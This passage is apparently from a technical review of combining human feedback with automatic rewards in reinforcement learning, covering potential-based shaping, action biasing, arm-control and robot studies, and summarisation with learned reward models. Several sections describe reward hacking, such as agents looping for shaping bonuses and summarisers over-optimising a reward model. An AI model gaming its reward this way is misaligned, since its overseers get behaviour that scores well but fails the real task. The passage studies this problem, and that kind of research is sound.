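A large weight also amplifies the person's mistakes. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reversed verdict overturns any correct automatic preference smaller than 1. A single weight therefore works best if the wrong automatic preferences are smaller than the correct ones. The useful range of weights can be narrow, as it was in one of the experiments that added decoded brain signals to an automatic reward.

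### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An added reward that looks harmless can change which behaviour is best. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) give the example of a cyclist on a short row of positions who loses 1 for each step and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. The cyclist now earns 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so each round trip gains 1 and the cyclist does best by never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, the cyclist loses 2 on each round trip, as with the original rewards.

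Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Every policy that is best with the added reward is then also best without it, and vice versa. The proof shows that $F$ lowers the best achievable return of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, and a detour earns nothing extra. (Without discounting, the final state needs a potential of 0.)

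*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. For a particular task, further changes can be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The agent then receives $R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the TD error of a perfect critic, and the best achievable return from every state is 0. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its value predictions. A person who can say which states are promising could therefore supply the critic's initial value predictions instead of a reward.

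### Why approval breaks the rule

Ordinary approval is not a potential-based reward. If it were, a trainer who gives +1 for a step towards the shelf would have to subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when the robot steps back. Few trainers do this, so the robot can earn net reward by moving back and forth. Trainers also usually judge the action, whereas a potential depends only on the state.

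Knox and Stone tried to convert a trainer's approval into a potential. They set $\Phi(s)$ to the highest judgement that a model of the trainer, $\hat R_H(s,a)$, predicted for any action in state $s$. Of eight ways to use the model, this one had the least effect on learning. They suspect the judgements contained information about which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were better than others. However, the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which states are better.

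A potential-based human reward is guaranteed to preserve the automatic reward's best policy, even if the automatic reward is wrong. In the cup example, it could help the robot find the front edge sooner, but it could never make the back of the shelf the better choice. Only a human reward that isn't potential-based can do that. Designers therefore have to decide which reward defines the task before they decide how to combine them. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications in robotics relied on simpler added rewards without this guarantee.

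### Guiding the action instead of changing the reward

Human input can also influence which action the agent tries, or the value it predicts for an action, without changing the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compares four methods on mountain car and on cart pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The learner, SARSA($\lambda$), predicts the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, so it has no separate actor. In each case, a person had trained the model $\hat R_H$ beforehand.

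| Method | Use of the approval model | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | adds $\beta \hat R_H$ to the reward | partial success | no significant effect |
| Q augmentation | adds $\beta \hat R_H$ to $Q$ for both learning and choosing | partial success | full success, but weaker |
| Action biasing | adds $\beta \hat R_H$ to $Q$ for choosing only | full success | full success |
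| Control sharing | takes the action that $\hat R_H$ rates highest, with probability $\beta$ | full success | full success |

A method fully succeeded if it collected more task reward than both the plain learner and the approval model alone, over the whole run and at its end. The table shows results for the best weight tested. Action biasing and control sharing also did best when Knox and Stone varied the weight, which matters because a designer rarely knows the right value in advance. They conclude that human input helps more when it guides the choice of action more directly and alters the learning update less. Reward shaping affects exploration only through the values, which it distorts. Action biasing leads the agent to good actions immediately and lets it learn their true values.

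Knox and Stone had already found in 2010 that action biasing was the most effective of eight methods on mountain car. They used two approval models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19, and action biasing collected the most reward over 500 episodes with both. The learner without human input had not caught up with most of the successful combinations even after 1,000 episodes, so the human input did more than speed up learning.

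The critic's starting values also mattered. When all predictions started at 0, above any return the car could achieve, every action the agent tried lost value. Guiding the agent towards good actions therefore made them look worse than untried ones. Nearly all the combinations worked better when the predictions started at about −120, a low estimate of a good policy's return.

Both studies measured success by the task reward, which made that reward correct by definition. They therefore show how to reach the task reward's goal faster, but not how to correct a wrong goal. Action biasing would be a poor way to correct one, since the critic would keep learning values from the faulty reward.

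The methods also need to be adjusted for an actor-critic learner, because the standard update assumes that the actor drew the action from its own policy. If a person's preferences helped choose the action, the learner has to correct for the difference or use an off-policy critic, as HIL-SERL does.

### Letting the human influence fade

In the 2010 study, Knox and Stone tested some methods with a fading weight, which they multiplied by 0.98 after each episode. This leaves 13 per cent of the original influence after 100 episodes and practically none after 500. Three of the four most successful methods had a fading weight, and none of the four least successful did. This suggests that fading helps, but the methods also differed in other ways. Fading also avoids the restriction on added rewards, because the automatic reward alone determines the best policy once the human term has gone.

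A fixed schedule is unsuitable if the trainer may step in at any time. For this case, Knox and Stone tied the weight to how recently the trainer had judged similar situations. Each feature of the state has a trace between 0 and 1, which rises during training and decays otherwise. The weight is

$$\beta = c\,\frac{e \cdot f}{\lVert f \rVert_1},$$

where $e$ is the list of traces, $f$ the list of present features and $c$ the maximum weight. If the present features overlap heavily with recently trained ones, the fraction may be 0.9. In a part of the task that the trainer has not touched, it may be 0.05. With a maximum of 100, the weights are 90 and 5.

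Agents trained this way did better than the plain learner in every condition, whether the trainer started immediately or after 20 to 25 episodes. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the authors was the trainer.

### An actor-critic robot with both rewards

*Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) compared automatic, human and combined rewards in an actor-critic learner. The only participant was a healthy 28-year-old man. He flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with the right arm of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, while an armband recorded his muscle signals. The learner had to make the robot's left elbow follow the same movement. A run lasted 40,000 steps, or about 20 minutes. The researchers also ran many tests with a simulated robot and simulated muscle signals.

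| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fixed automatic | +1 within 0.1 radian of the target, otherwise −0.5 |
| Relative automatic | +1 within 0.1 radian, otherwise minus the distance from the target |
| Human only | +1 or −0.5 for a key press |
| Combined | fixed automatic reward plus human reward |

Mathewson and Pilarski measured the average angle error over the whole run and over its last 10,000 and 5,000 steps. Human reward alone gave the largest errors. In simulation, the relative reward did better than the fixed one, and adding human feedback to the fixed reward reduced the errors. With the physical robot and live muscle signals, the combined reward produced errors within the range of the simulated runs, although physical robots otherwise did worse. Mathewson and Pilarski take this as a sign that human feedback may help, especially where the automatic reward provides little information.

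The evidence is thin. With one participant and few runs on the physical robot, chance or his particular way of judging could explain the differences. The researchers had also tuned the learner's settings in simulation, which may not have suited the physical robot.

Human feedback also carried little weight against the automatic reward in the combined condition. At about 33 steps per second, the agent received about 33 points a second while the elbow was on target, and one disapproving key press took away half a point. Human feedback could therefore speed up learning of the programmed goal but could hardly replace that goal. Mathewson and Pilarski warn that adding human reward may change the task the agent is learning, and that inconsistent feedback would then make learning unstable. They suggest potential-based rewards as a remedy, which would suit their experiment because the angle error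 was the true measure of success.

### Corrections for a faulty proxy

Human feedback and automatic rewards may both be wrong, but in different situations. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) based their method, ICoPro, on this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*. The agent shows a person a short stretch of behaviour, and the person may pick one step and name a better action. With 18 possible actions, this correction gives the agent more information than a "no" because it singles out one action as the best instead of only ruling one out.

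ICoPro repeats three phases. It collects behaviour and corrections, then adjusts the predicted values until they agree with most of the corrections, and finally trains on the proxy reward while holding on to the corrections. The corrections enter through a margin loss:

$$L = \max_a \left[\,Q(s,a) + l(a^L,a)\,\right] - Q(s,a^L).$$

Here $a^L$ is the corrected action, and $l$ is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for all others. Suppose the predicted value is 2.5 for staying in lane and 2.0 for changing lanes, the person says to change lanes, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is $3.0 - 2.0 = 1.0$, and it reaches 0 only when the predicted value of changing lanes is at least 0.5 higher than that of staying in lane. In the last phase, the learner also treats its own preferred actions in unlabelled states as weak labels, which stabilises training and saves human effort.

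Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games with simulated labellers, who corrected at most 1 per cent of the steps. The table gives average scores for the larger number of corrections. The third column shows the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | Both | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
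| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

Combining the corrections with the proxy reward worked at least as well as using either alone, though in Alien the proxy added nothing to the corrections. The simulated labellers had learned from the same proxy reward, so the Atari results show that corrections speed up learning but are little evidence of whether they can fix a wrong goal.

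A small study with real people in a driving simulator provides a better test. The proxy only penalised crashes, and people gave 500 corrections. The car learned to overtake others at high speed, which it had never learned from the proxy alone, and crashed in 22 per cent of episodes. A policy that only imitated the corrections was slightly slower and crashed in 41 per cent. The proxy made up for some of the flaws in the human input, although 22 per cent is still a high crash rate. In tests with simulated labellers, the method also worked well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random.

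ICoPro has no actor and requires a finite set of actions, so a robot arm with continuous movements would need a different version. HIL-SERL is a closely related method for that case.

Another approach is to repair the reward program. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to write several reward programs, train a soft actor-critic policy on each, watch videos of the results and revise the best program, repeating this for five rounds. An earlier method, Eureka, revises programs using only numerical results, and its humanoid robot threw a package that it was supposed to push. Robots trained with the new method followed such instructions better on four humanoid tasks, with a similar success rate. But another language model judged how well the robots followed instructions, so human judges might rate them differently.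 A person could do the reviewing with little effort, since they would watch a few videos per round instead of judging every episode.

### Checking only some episodes

The automatic reward can also be used to choose which episodes a person labels first. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) recorded 100 episodes of random play in the Atari games Bowling and Skiing, sorted them by score and had a person label the best ones first. This makes sense when nearly all the other episodes are failures, because the high-scoring ones are the most likely to contain something worth praising. The person marked states and actions as good or bad, and could answer "not sure" or skip the rest of an episode.

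Ten small networks with shared early layers learned from these labels. If they largely agreed that an action or a state was good, the agent received a bonus of 0.2 or 0.1 on top of the game's reward. If they disagreed too much, a sign that the labels were unclear, the agent received only the game's reward.

In Bowling, the combination averaged 187 over five runs. Deep TAMER, which uses human feedback alone, had scored about 180 in earlier work, and a standard learner with only the game's reward had scored 70.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the human labels, and the added benefit of the game's reward is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues also had to penalise the agent for staying almost still, because it could otherwise collect bonuses without making progress.

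High-scoring episodes are worth checking later in training too, because they will include any that exploit the program. Singh and colleagues looked for false positives in a similar way, by asking about a classifier's most confident successes. But a person who sees only high-scoring episodes will never find successes that the program missed, such as when the arm hid the cup from the camera. Finding these requires checking some low-scoring episodes as well, preferably doubtful ones, such as those where the program disagrees with a reward model trained on human labels.

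How many episodes must a person check to make a trick unprofitable? Suppose the trick always earns 1 from the program, the person checks a random share $q$ of approved episodes, and each exposed trick earns $-c$ instead. Honest behaviour succeeds with probability $p$. The trick then pays less than honest behaviour if

$$(1-q) - qc < p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{1-p}{1+c}.$$

At a success rate of 10 per cent, the person has to check more than 90 per cent of approvals if an exposed trick earns 0, but just over 9 per cent if it incurs a penalty of 9. A large penalty reduces the checking needed but makes learning noisier, and a real success that the person wrongly rejects is heavily penalised.

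### When to drop the automatic reward

If the automatic reward is correct but hard to reach, it should stay and the human input should be gradually reduced. Knox and Stone expect human input to help most in tasks that need much exploration before any reward arrives, tasks where a learner gets stuck in mediocre solutions, and tasks with a noisy reward. Using the human input to guide the choice of action is then the safest method, since a trainer's mistakes do not change the goal.

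If a program measures one part of the task correctly but not another, designers can use it for the first part and human judgement for the second. Amin and colleagues did this when they had people judge whether a robot had folded the laundry and a program count the steps it took. The two signals measured different things, so the only trade-off between them was how heavily to penalize a failure relative to lost time.

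The automatic reward should be dropped when the agent can earn it without limit by doing the wrong thing. If a boat can score points by circling forever, those points will eventually outweigh any single human judgement at the end of the race. Weighting the human reward heavily enough to prevent this would leave the automatic reward with almost no influence. If the automatic reward still helps the agent get started, its weight can fade while the human weight stays constant, which is the reverse of Knox and Stone's schedule. They did not test this version, and it would require enough human labels to support learning alone by the time the automatic reward is gone.

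## Human and automatic rewards compared: stability and final quality

A designer deciding whether to keep, drop or supplement an automatic reward needs to know how each choice affects whether training reliably leads to a good policy (stability) and how good the final policy is (final quality). Experimenters differ in how they measure these, and some measure only one.

### What to measure

The simplest measure of stability is the spread between runs. Experimenters train the same learner several times, changing only the random numbers or the trainer, and compare the results. Two rewards may both lead to an average success rate of 80 per cent, but if one always gives between 78 and 82 and the other gives either 100 or 60, only the first is dependable, and a single run would not show this.

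Performance can also collapse or drift later in a run after it has been good. Experimenters have to track true success during training to notice this, because the reward may keep rising while the policy gets worse. Another sign of stability is that the critic's TD error shrinks until only the unpredictable part of the reward is left. That part is larger when a person presses a key now and then than when a program gives a reward at every step. But a small error doesn't prove that the agent is succeeding, since if an agent always fails, its critic soon makes no errors either.

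Final quality is how well the finished policy does on tasks it has not trained on, with learning and random exploration switched off. It has to be measured separately from the training reward, because a policy that exploits its reward will score well by that reward, whether the reward came from a program or a person. If people supplied the reward, the separate measurement could come from a sensor that played no part in training, or from other people who have more time to judge.

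### Ten people train a simulated arm

Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) made the fullest comparison with an actor-critic learner in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*. They used the same kind of simulated arm as in their 2016 study of pseudo-human rewards. The actor and the critic were networks of 22 and 17 neurons. The actor started as a copy of a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a conventional controller that drives each joint towards its target angle and damps the movement. The critic learned to predict the rewards of this starting policy before the actor began to change.

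Ten adults without neurological impairments each rated 2,500 reaches in five sessions of about an hour. Each session consisted of 50 different reaches repeated ten times, and started with the controller that the same person had trained in the previous session. After each two-second reach, the person had four seconds to click on a rating from −2 (very poor) to 2 (very good). The researchers suggested criteria, but people could use their own.

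The rating did not replace the automatic reward. At each step $t$ the learner received

$$R_t = -0.016\sum_{i=1}^{6} u_i^2 \;-\; d_t \;+\; 20\,h_t,$$

where $u_i$ is the stimulation of muscle $i$ (from 0 to 1), $d_t$ is the distance between hand and target, and $h_t$ is the rating, which is 0 except at the last step. The researchers chose the weight of 20 after pilot experiments. If the distance is in metres, a hand that stayed at the average starting distance of 32 cm would lose 32 points over the 100 steps, and a rating of −2 would cost another 40. The ratings therefore had a large influence, but the automatic reward still guided the arm towards the target at every step.

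For comparison, the researchers trained ten controllers with the automatic reward alone and ten with pseudo-human ratings, which a program generated with the same scale and weight as the human ratings. As in 2016, a reach succeeded if the hand ended in the target zone after spending at least 100 ms there.

All three kinds of training improved on the PD controller, which succeeded in 40 per cent of the training reaches. From the second session onwards, controllers trained with human ratings succeeded more often than those trained with the automatic reward alone (p = 0.03), and the difference was clear by the last session (p = 0.0001). Success rates with human and pseudo-human ratings did not differ significantly in the last session (p = 0.07). A straight line fitted to the success rates with human ratings starts at 64.1 per cent and rises by 4.1 points per session, to about 85 per cent in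 the fifth. A curve did not fit significantly better, so there was no sign that performance collapsed or levelled off.

The researchers then tested the controllers on 500 new reaches, with learning and exploration switched off. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across controllers in brackets.

| | Human ratings | Pseudo-human ratings | PD controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.26% (1.18) | 99.20% (0.41) | 43.0% |
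| Time until the hand settled | 1.01 s (0.07) | 0.95 s (0.02) | 1.36 s |
| Overshoot | 12.83 cm (0.92) | 11.58 cm (0.63) | 12.88 cm |

Success was probably higher than during training because random exploration no longer disturbed the movements. The test reaches were also slightly shorter, at 28 cm on average. Controllers trained with pseudo-human ratings did significantly better on all three measures (p = 0.03 each), but they still failed about four times in 500 reaches, compared with only about nine for those trained with human ratings. The spread between controllers was nearly three times as large with human ratings. Some of that spread must come from differences between the ten people, whereas the pseudo-human runs all used the same rule.

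The success measure also favoured the program, whose rule used the same target zone and 100 ms, while the people never saw where the zone ended. People could respond to other qualities, such as whether a movement looked natural, but nobody measured whether this made their controllers' movements more natural. Human ratings brought practically no improvement over the PD controller on overshoot, which the program's rule explicitly penalised.

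A more serious gap is that the final test did not include the controllers trained with the automatic reward alone. The evidence that human ratings work better than that reward therefore comes from success during training, on reaches the controllers had practised many times. The 98.26 per cent result shows that training with human ratings produced good controllers, but not how much of their quality on new reaches came from the ratings.

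### Why inconsistent ratings did little harm

People do not always rate the same movement the same way. To measure this, Jagodnik and colleagues had each person rate a video of 50 reaches at the start and end of every session, ten times in all. They took the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each reach and averaged it over the 50 reaches. This measure of consistency had no detectable link with how well the person's controller performed at the end of training ($\rho = 0.03$, p = 0.93). The researchers also found no link between success and how positive the ratings were. Eight of the ten people gave mostly positive ratings, and two gave mostly negative ones.

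Both results fit the theory. The agent cannot exploit random inconsistency in the ratings, and when each episode gets one rating, the critic learns to predict a rater's constant generosity.

Most people's ratings hardly rose as the controllers improved. Between the first and last sessions, the average rating increased by only 0.05 among the six less positive people and by 0.47 among the other four. The pseudo-human ratings, by contrast, became more positive in every session. People may have raised their standards as the arm got better, as the participants who trained the virtual dog did. They may also have given lower ratings for faults that the success measure ignored.

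Ten raters are too few to rule out an effect of consistency, since a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65. The set-up also limited the harm that careless ratings could do. The controllers succeeded in about 40 per cent of reaches before training, so people had good attempts to praise from the start, and the automatic reward still favoured moving the hand towards the target whatever people clicked. An untrained arm with only human ratings might be much more sensitive to careless raters. The study did not test this, so it is evidence for adding human ratings to an automatic reward but not for replacing that reward with them.

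The researchers chose five rating levels after pilot experiments in which learning was measurably better with five levels than with three, and about the same with seven. They also thought that finer gradations might confuse people and slow them down. The pilot results agree with the translation experiment in which ratings with six or more levels caused no loss. The pilots did not test a plain yes or no, but since three levels made learning worse than five did, two probably would too.

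Jagodnik and colleagues recommend training a controller with pseudo-human ratings in simulation and then letting the patient's own ratings adapt it. They did not test this switch, and their data suggest a problem with it. Since the program's ratings were more positive than people's, a critic trained on them would overestimate the patient's ratings. After the switch, even a good reach would often produce a negative TD error, and training would shift the actor away from that reach until the critic had adjusted. Pausing the actor's learning while the critic adjusts to the patient's ratings would avoid this.

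### When more optimisation lowers quality

In the arm study, success was still rising when training stopped, but longer training can also make a policy worse. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* with language models that summarised Reddit posts. ROUGE, the usual automatic metric for this task, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. As an alternative, the researchers collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer.

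They then trained the summariser with PPO. Each token, a word or part of a word, was an action, and the reward arrived when the summary $y$ of a post $x$ was complete:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes summaries that the new policy $\pi$ produces much more often than $\pi_0$ did. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from $\pi_0$ to raise the reward model's score. The critic was a separate network that began as a copy of the reward model. Separate networks earned more reward than a shared one, because changes to the critic in a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

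The researchers trained several policies with different values of $\beta$ to see how far a policy can safely be optimised, and had people compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With mild optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before. With stronger optimisation, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is over-optimisation of a reward model, a form of reward hacking. It can happen even when training is stable, because the learner is successfully maximising the wrong objective.

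Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger model preferred the improved version only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for human judges. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller model preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end in about two thirds of cases. More labels reduce such errors only slowly, since doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

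Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models using best-of-N sampling rather than PPO. In this method, a fixed model writes $N$ summaries of a post and the highest-scoring one is chosen. A larger $N$, which went up to 2,048, means stronger optimisation. People's preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the three reward models tested. Beyond the peak, choosing from more candidates made the summaries worse.

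Rare errors in a metric can make it harmful to choose from more candidates. Suppose a metric gives its highest score to one bad summary in every 1,000. The chance that one of these summaries is among the candidates, and therefore wins, is 1 per cent with ten candidates and 87 per cent with 2,048.

Best-of-N has neither an actor nor a critic, so it can be used to compare the rewards themselves but not the stability of learning from them. It also stays much closer to the original model. The standard measure of this distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ for best-of-N, or 6.6 for 2,048 candidates, while one of the PPO policies reached 250. But people rated the two methods' summaries about equally when their average reward was the same. ROUGE would therefore probably have been the worse reward for PPO too, though the study did not test this directly.

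ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human judgements in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, but in about 50 per cent, the level of chance, for summaries from the model trained on human preferences. The reward model still matched human judgements in 62 per cent of this second set of comparisons. A metric that tracks human judgements before training can therefore stop doing so by the end.

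People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to human-written ones in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Part of this preference was due to length, since the models trained on human judgements wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points. The judges were also the same kind of people who had supplied the training labels, so any weakness they shared would raise both the reward and the measured quality. The researchers agreed with the labellers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (73 per cent).

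### Human verdicts and learned scores on robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest recent comparison on real robots between rewards from a person and rewards from vision-language models. The researchers trained a robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. The arm started with a pretrained policy that turns random noise into movements, and DSRL, an actor-critic method, learned which noise to feed into it. The reward came once per episode. A person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while two models each gave a score from 1 to 5: RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained to score robot videos, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

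| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The person's lead over Gemini is too large to be chance on either task, but equally good policies could easily produce the lead over RoboReward 8B (15 successes against 10 on one task and 18 against 16 on the other). The success rates don't include the spread between training runs, so they measure final quality but not stability. Human effort was small, since training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 per episode, and the person may have given fewer than 100 verdicts per task if most episodes ran to the limit.

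The person did best despite using the coarser scale. In simulation, Lee and colleagues had found that exact yes-or-no rewards worked well, but that a model trained to imitate them worked much worse as a reward than one trained to imitate progress scores. Scores with five levels worked about as well as continuous ones. Imitating progress scores probably works better because a wrong score is often only one level off, whereas a wrong yes or no is always completely wrong. A person who judges every episode can therefore keep to yes or no, but someone labelling data for a reward model should probably grade partial success.

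In the same simulations, reward models that were more accurate on recorded episodes led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The results on the real arm fit this pattern, since RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 levels on average and Gemini by 0.91. But that difference of about a quarter of a level seems small next to the difference between success rates of 50 and 10 per cent, so average error does not indicate how large the effect on training will be.

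Automatic scores have continued to improve. *FLORA* (October 2026) tested a newer reward model on the same 2,831 human-labelled episodes and reported an error 27.8 per cent lower than that of another model, Astra. The advantage came from partially completed tasks, so it could help a learner that receives graded rewards but matters less if the reward is only for complete success.

*Event2Reward* (2026), also from October, used human labelling to supplement a sparse reward. A person spent about a minute marking events in five imperfect attempts at a task, and a reward model was trained on these labels to reward progress. On plug insertion, a robot with this added reward succeeded ten times in a row after 15 minutes, compared with about 45 minutes for the sparse reward alone. Each figure comes from a single run. The ten-in-a-row test also mainly measures learning speed rather than final reliability,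 because a policy that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of passing on any given ten attempts.

The work of 2025 and 2026 appears to include no controlled comparison between live human verdicts and a hand-written reward program. Such a comparison would need the same learner and amount of experience for both rewards, several training runs per condition, and a final test based on neither reward. Lee and colleagues compared a person's judgements with learned scores, and *Event2Reward* compared a sparse reward with and without a learned addition. The brain-signal experiments replayed old recordings or used signals from people who were not judging the agent.

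### The comparisons side by side

The table lists experiments that compared an automatic reward with a human signal or an imitation of one. "Replaced" means the human signal took the place of the automatic reward, and "added" means the learner used both. Only the 2011 prosthesis study reported on the critic's error, so most entries under stability concern the number of runs and how much they varied.

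| Study | Task and learner | Automatic reward | Human signal | Replaced or added | Stability | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilarski and colleagues | Simulated prosthesis; actor-critic | On target or not, at every step | Key presses | Replaced | Critic's error stayed high until each press had a decaying after-effect | Both mostly on target; no success rate |
| Knox and Stone, 2012 | Mountain car and cart pole; SARSA(λ) | Task reward | Model of a trainer's approval | Added to the reward or used to guide actions | Guiding actions was less sensitive to the weight | Guiding actions worked better than adding reward |
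| Jagodnik and colleagues, 2016 | Simulated arm; actor-critic | Distance and effort | Pseudo-human score per episode | Added | Trained controllers stayed stable in the long term | 94.0% success against 69.6% |
| Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016 | Robot elbow; actor-critic | On target or not, or distance | Key presses | Both tested | One participant, few runs on the physical robot | Largest errors when replaced; smaller errors when added in simulation |
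| Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017 | Simulated robot elbow; actor-critic | Distance from target | Key presses from 13 people | Added | Converged with and without feedback | No significant difference |
| Jagodnik and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated arm; actor-critic | Distance and effort | Ratings from −2 to 2 per episode | Added | Steady improvement; more spread than with pseudo-human ratings | Better than automatic in training; 98.26% on new reaches, where automatic alone was not tested |
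| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Eight simulated tasks; TRPO | Built-in reward | 700 comparisons of clips | Replaced | Less stable than the built-in reward | Nearly as good; better on Ant |
| Christiano and colleagues, games | Seven Atari games; A2C | Game score | 5,500 comparisons of clips | Replaced | One run per game | Better in Enduro; stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Fu and colleagues | Three simulated tasks; TRPO | True binary reward | Pictures of success | Replaced | Wide spread for the four-legged robot | Closer to the goal on two tasks |
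| Singh and colleagues | Draping a cloth; soft actor-critic | Gripper's distance from a position | Pictures of success and 50 answers | Replaced | Ten trials | 100% success; the automatic reward failed |
| Xiao and colleagues | Atari Bowling; deep network | Game score | Labels for states and actions | Added | Five runs | 187 points against 70.5 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries; best-of-N, no learning | ROUGE | Reward model trained on comparisons | Replaced | Quality under ROUGE peaked sooner | Much higher peak with the reward models |
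| Jiang and colleagues | Simulated driving; no actor | Penalty for crashes | 500 corrections | Added | Small study | Learned to overtake, but crashed in 22% of episodes |
| Kim, Shin and Lee | Simulated robot arm; soft actor-critic | Sparse or dense reward | Decoded brain signals | Added to the sparse reward | Very wide spread | 0.39 success; 0.00 with sparse reward alone, 0.54 with dense |
| Kim, Shin and Jang | Simulated robot arm | Task reward | Decoded brain signals | Added | Very wide spread; sensitive to the weight | 0.37 success at the best weight, 0.22 without |
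| Santaniello and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated robot arm; actor-critic | Task reward | Decoded brain signals | Added to the reward or to the critic's estimates | Gain shrank when the decoder was noisier | Little or no gain through the reward; faster learning through the critic |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Emergency braking in simulated driving | Reward for safe driving | Predicted brain response | Added | Wide spread over five runs | 79 out of 100 against 16 |
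| Lee and colleagues, *RoboReward* | Two tasks on a real arm; DSRL | Learned score from 1 to 5 | Yes or no per episode | Replaced | 20 trials per task | 75% and 90% success against 50% and 80% for the better model |
| *Event2Reward* | Plug insertion on a real robot; SERL | Sparse task reward | Events marked in five attempts | Added | One run per method | Ten successes in a row after 15 minutes against about 45 |
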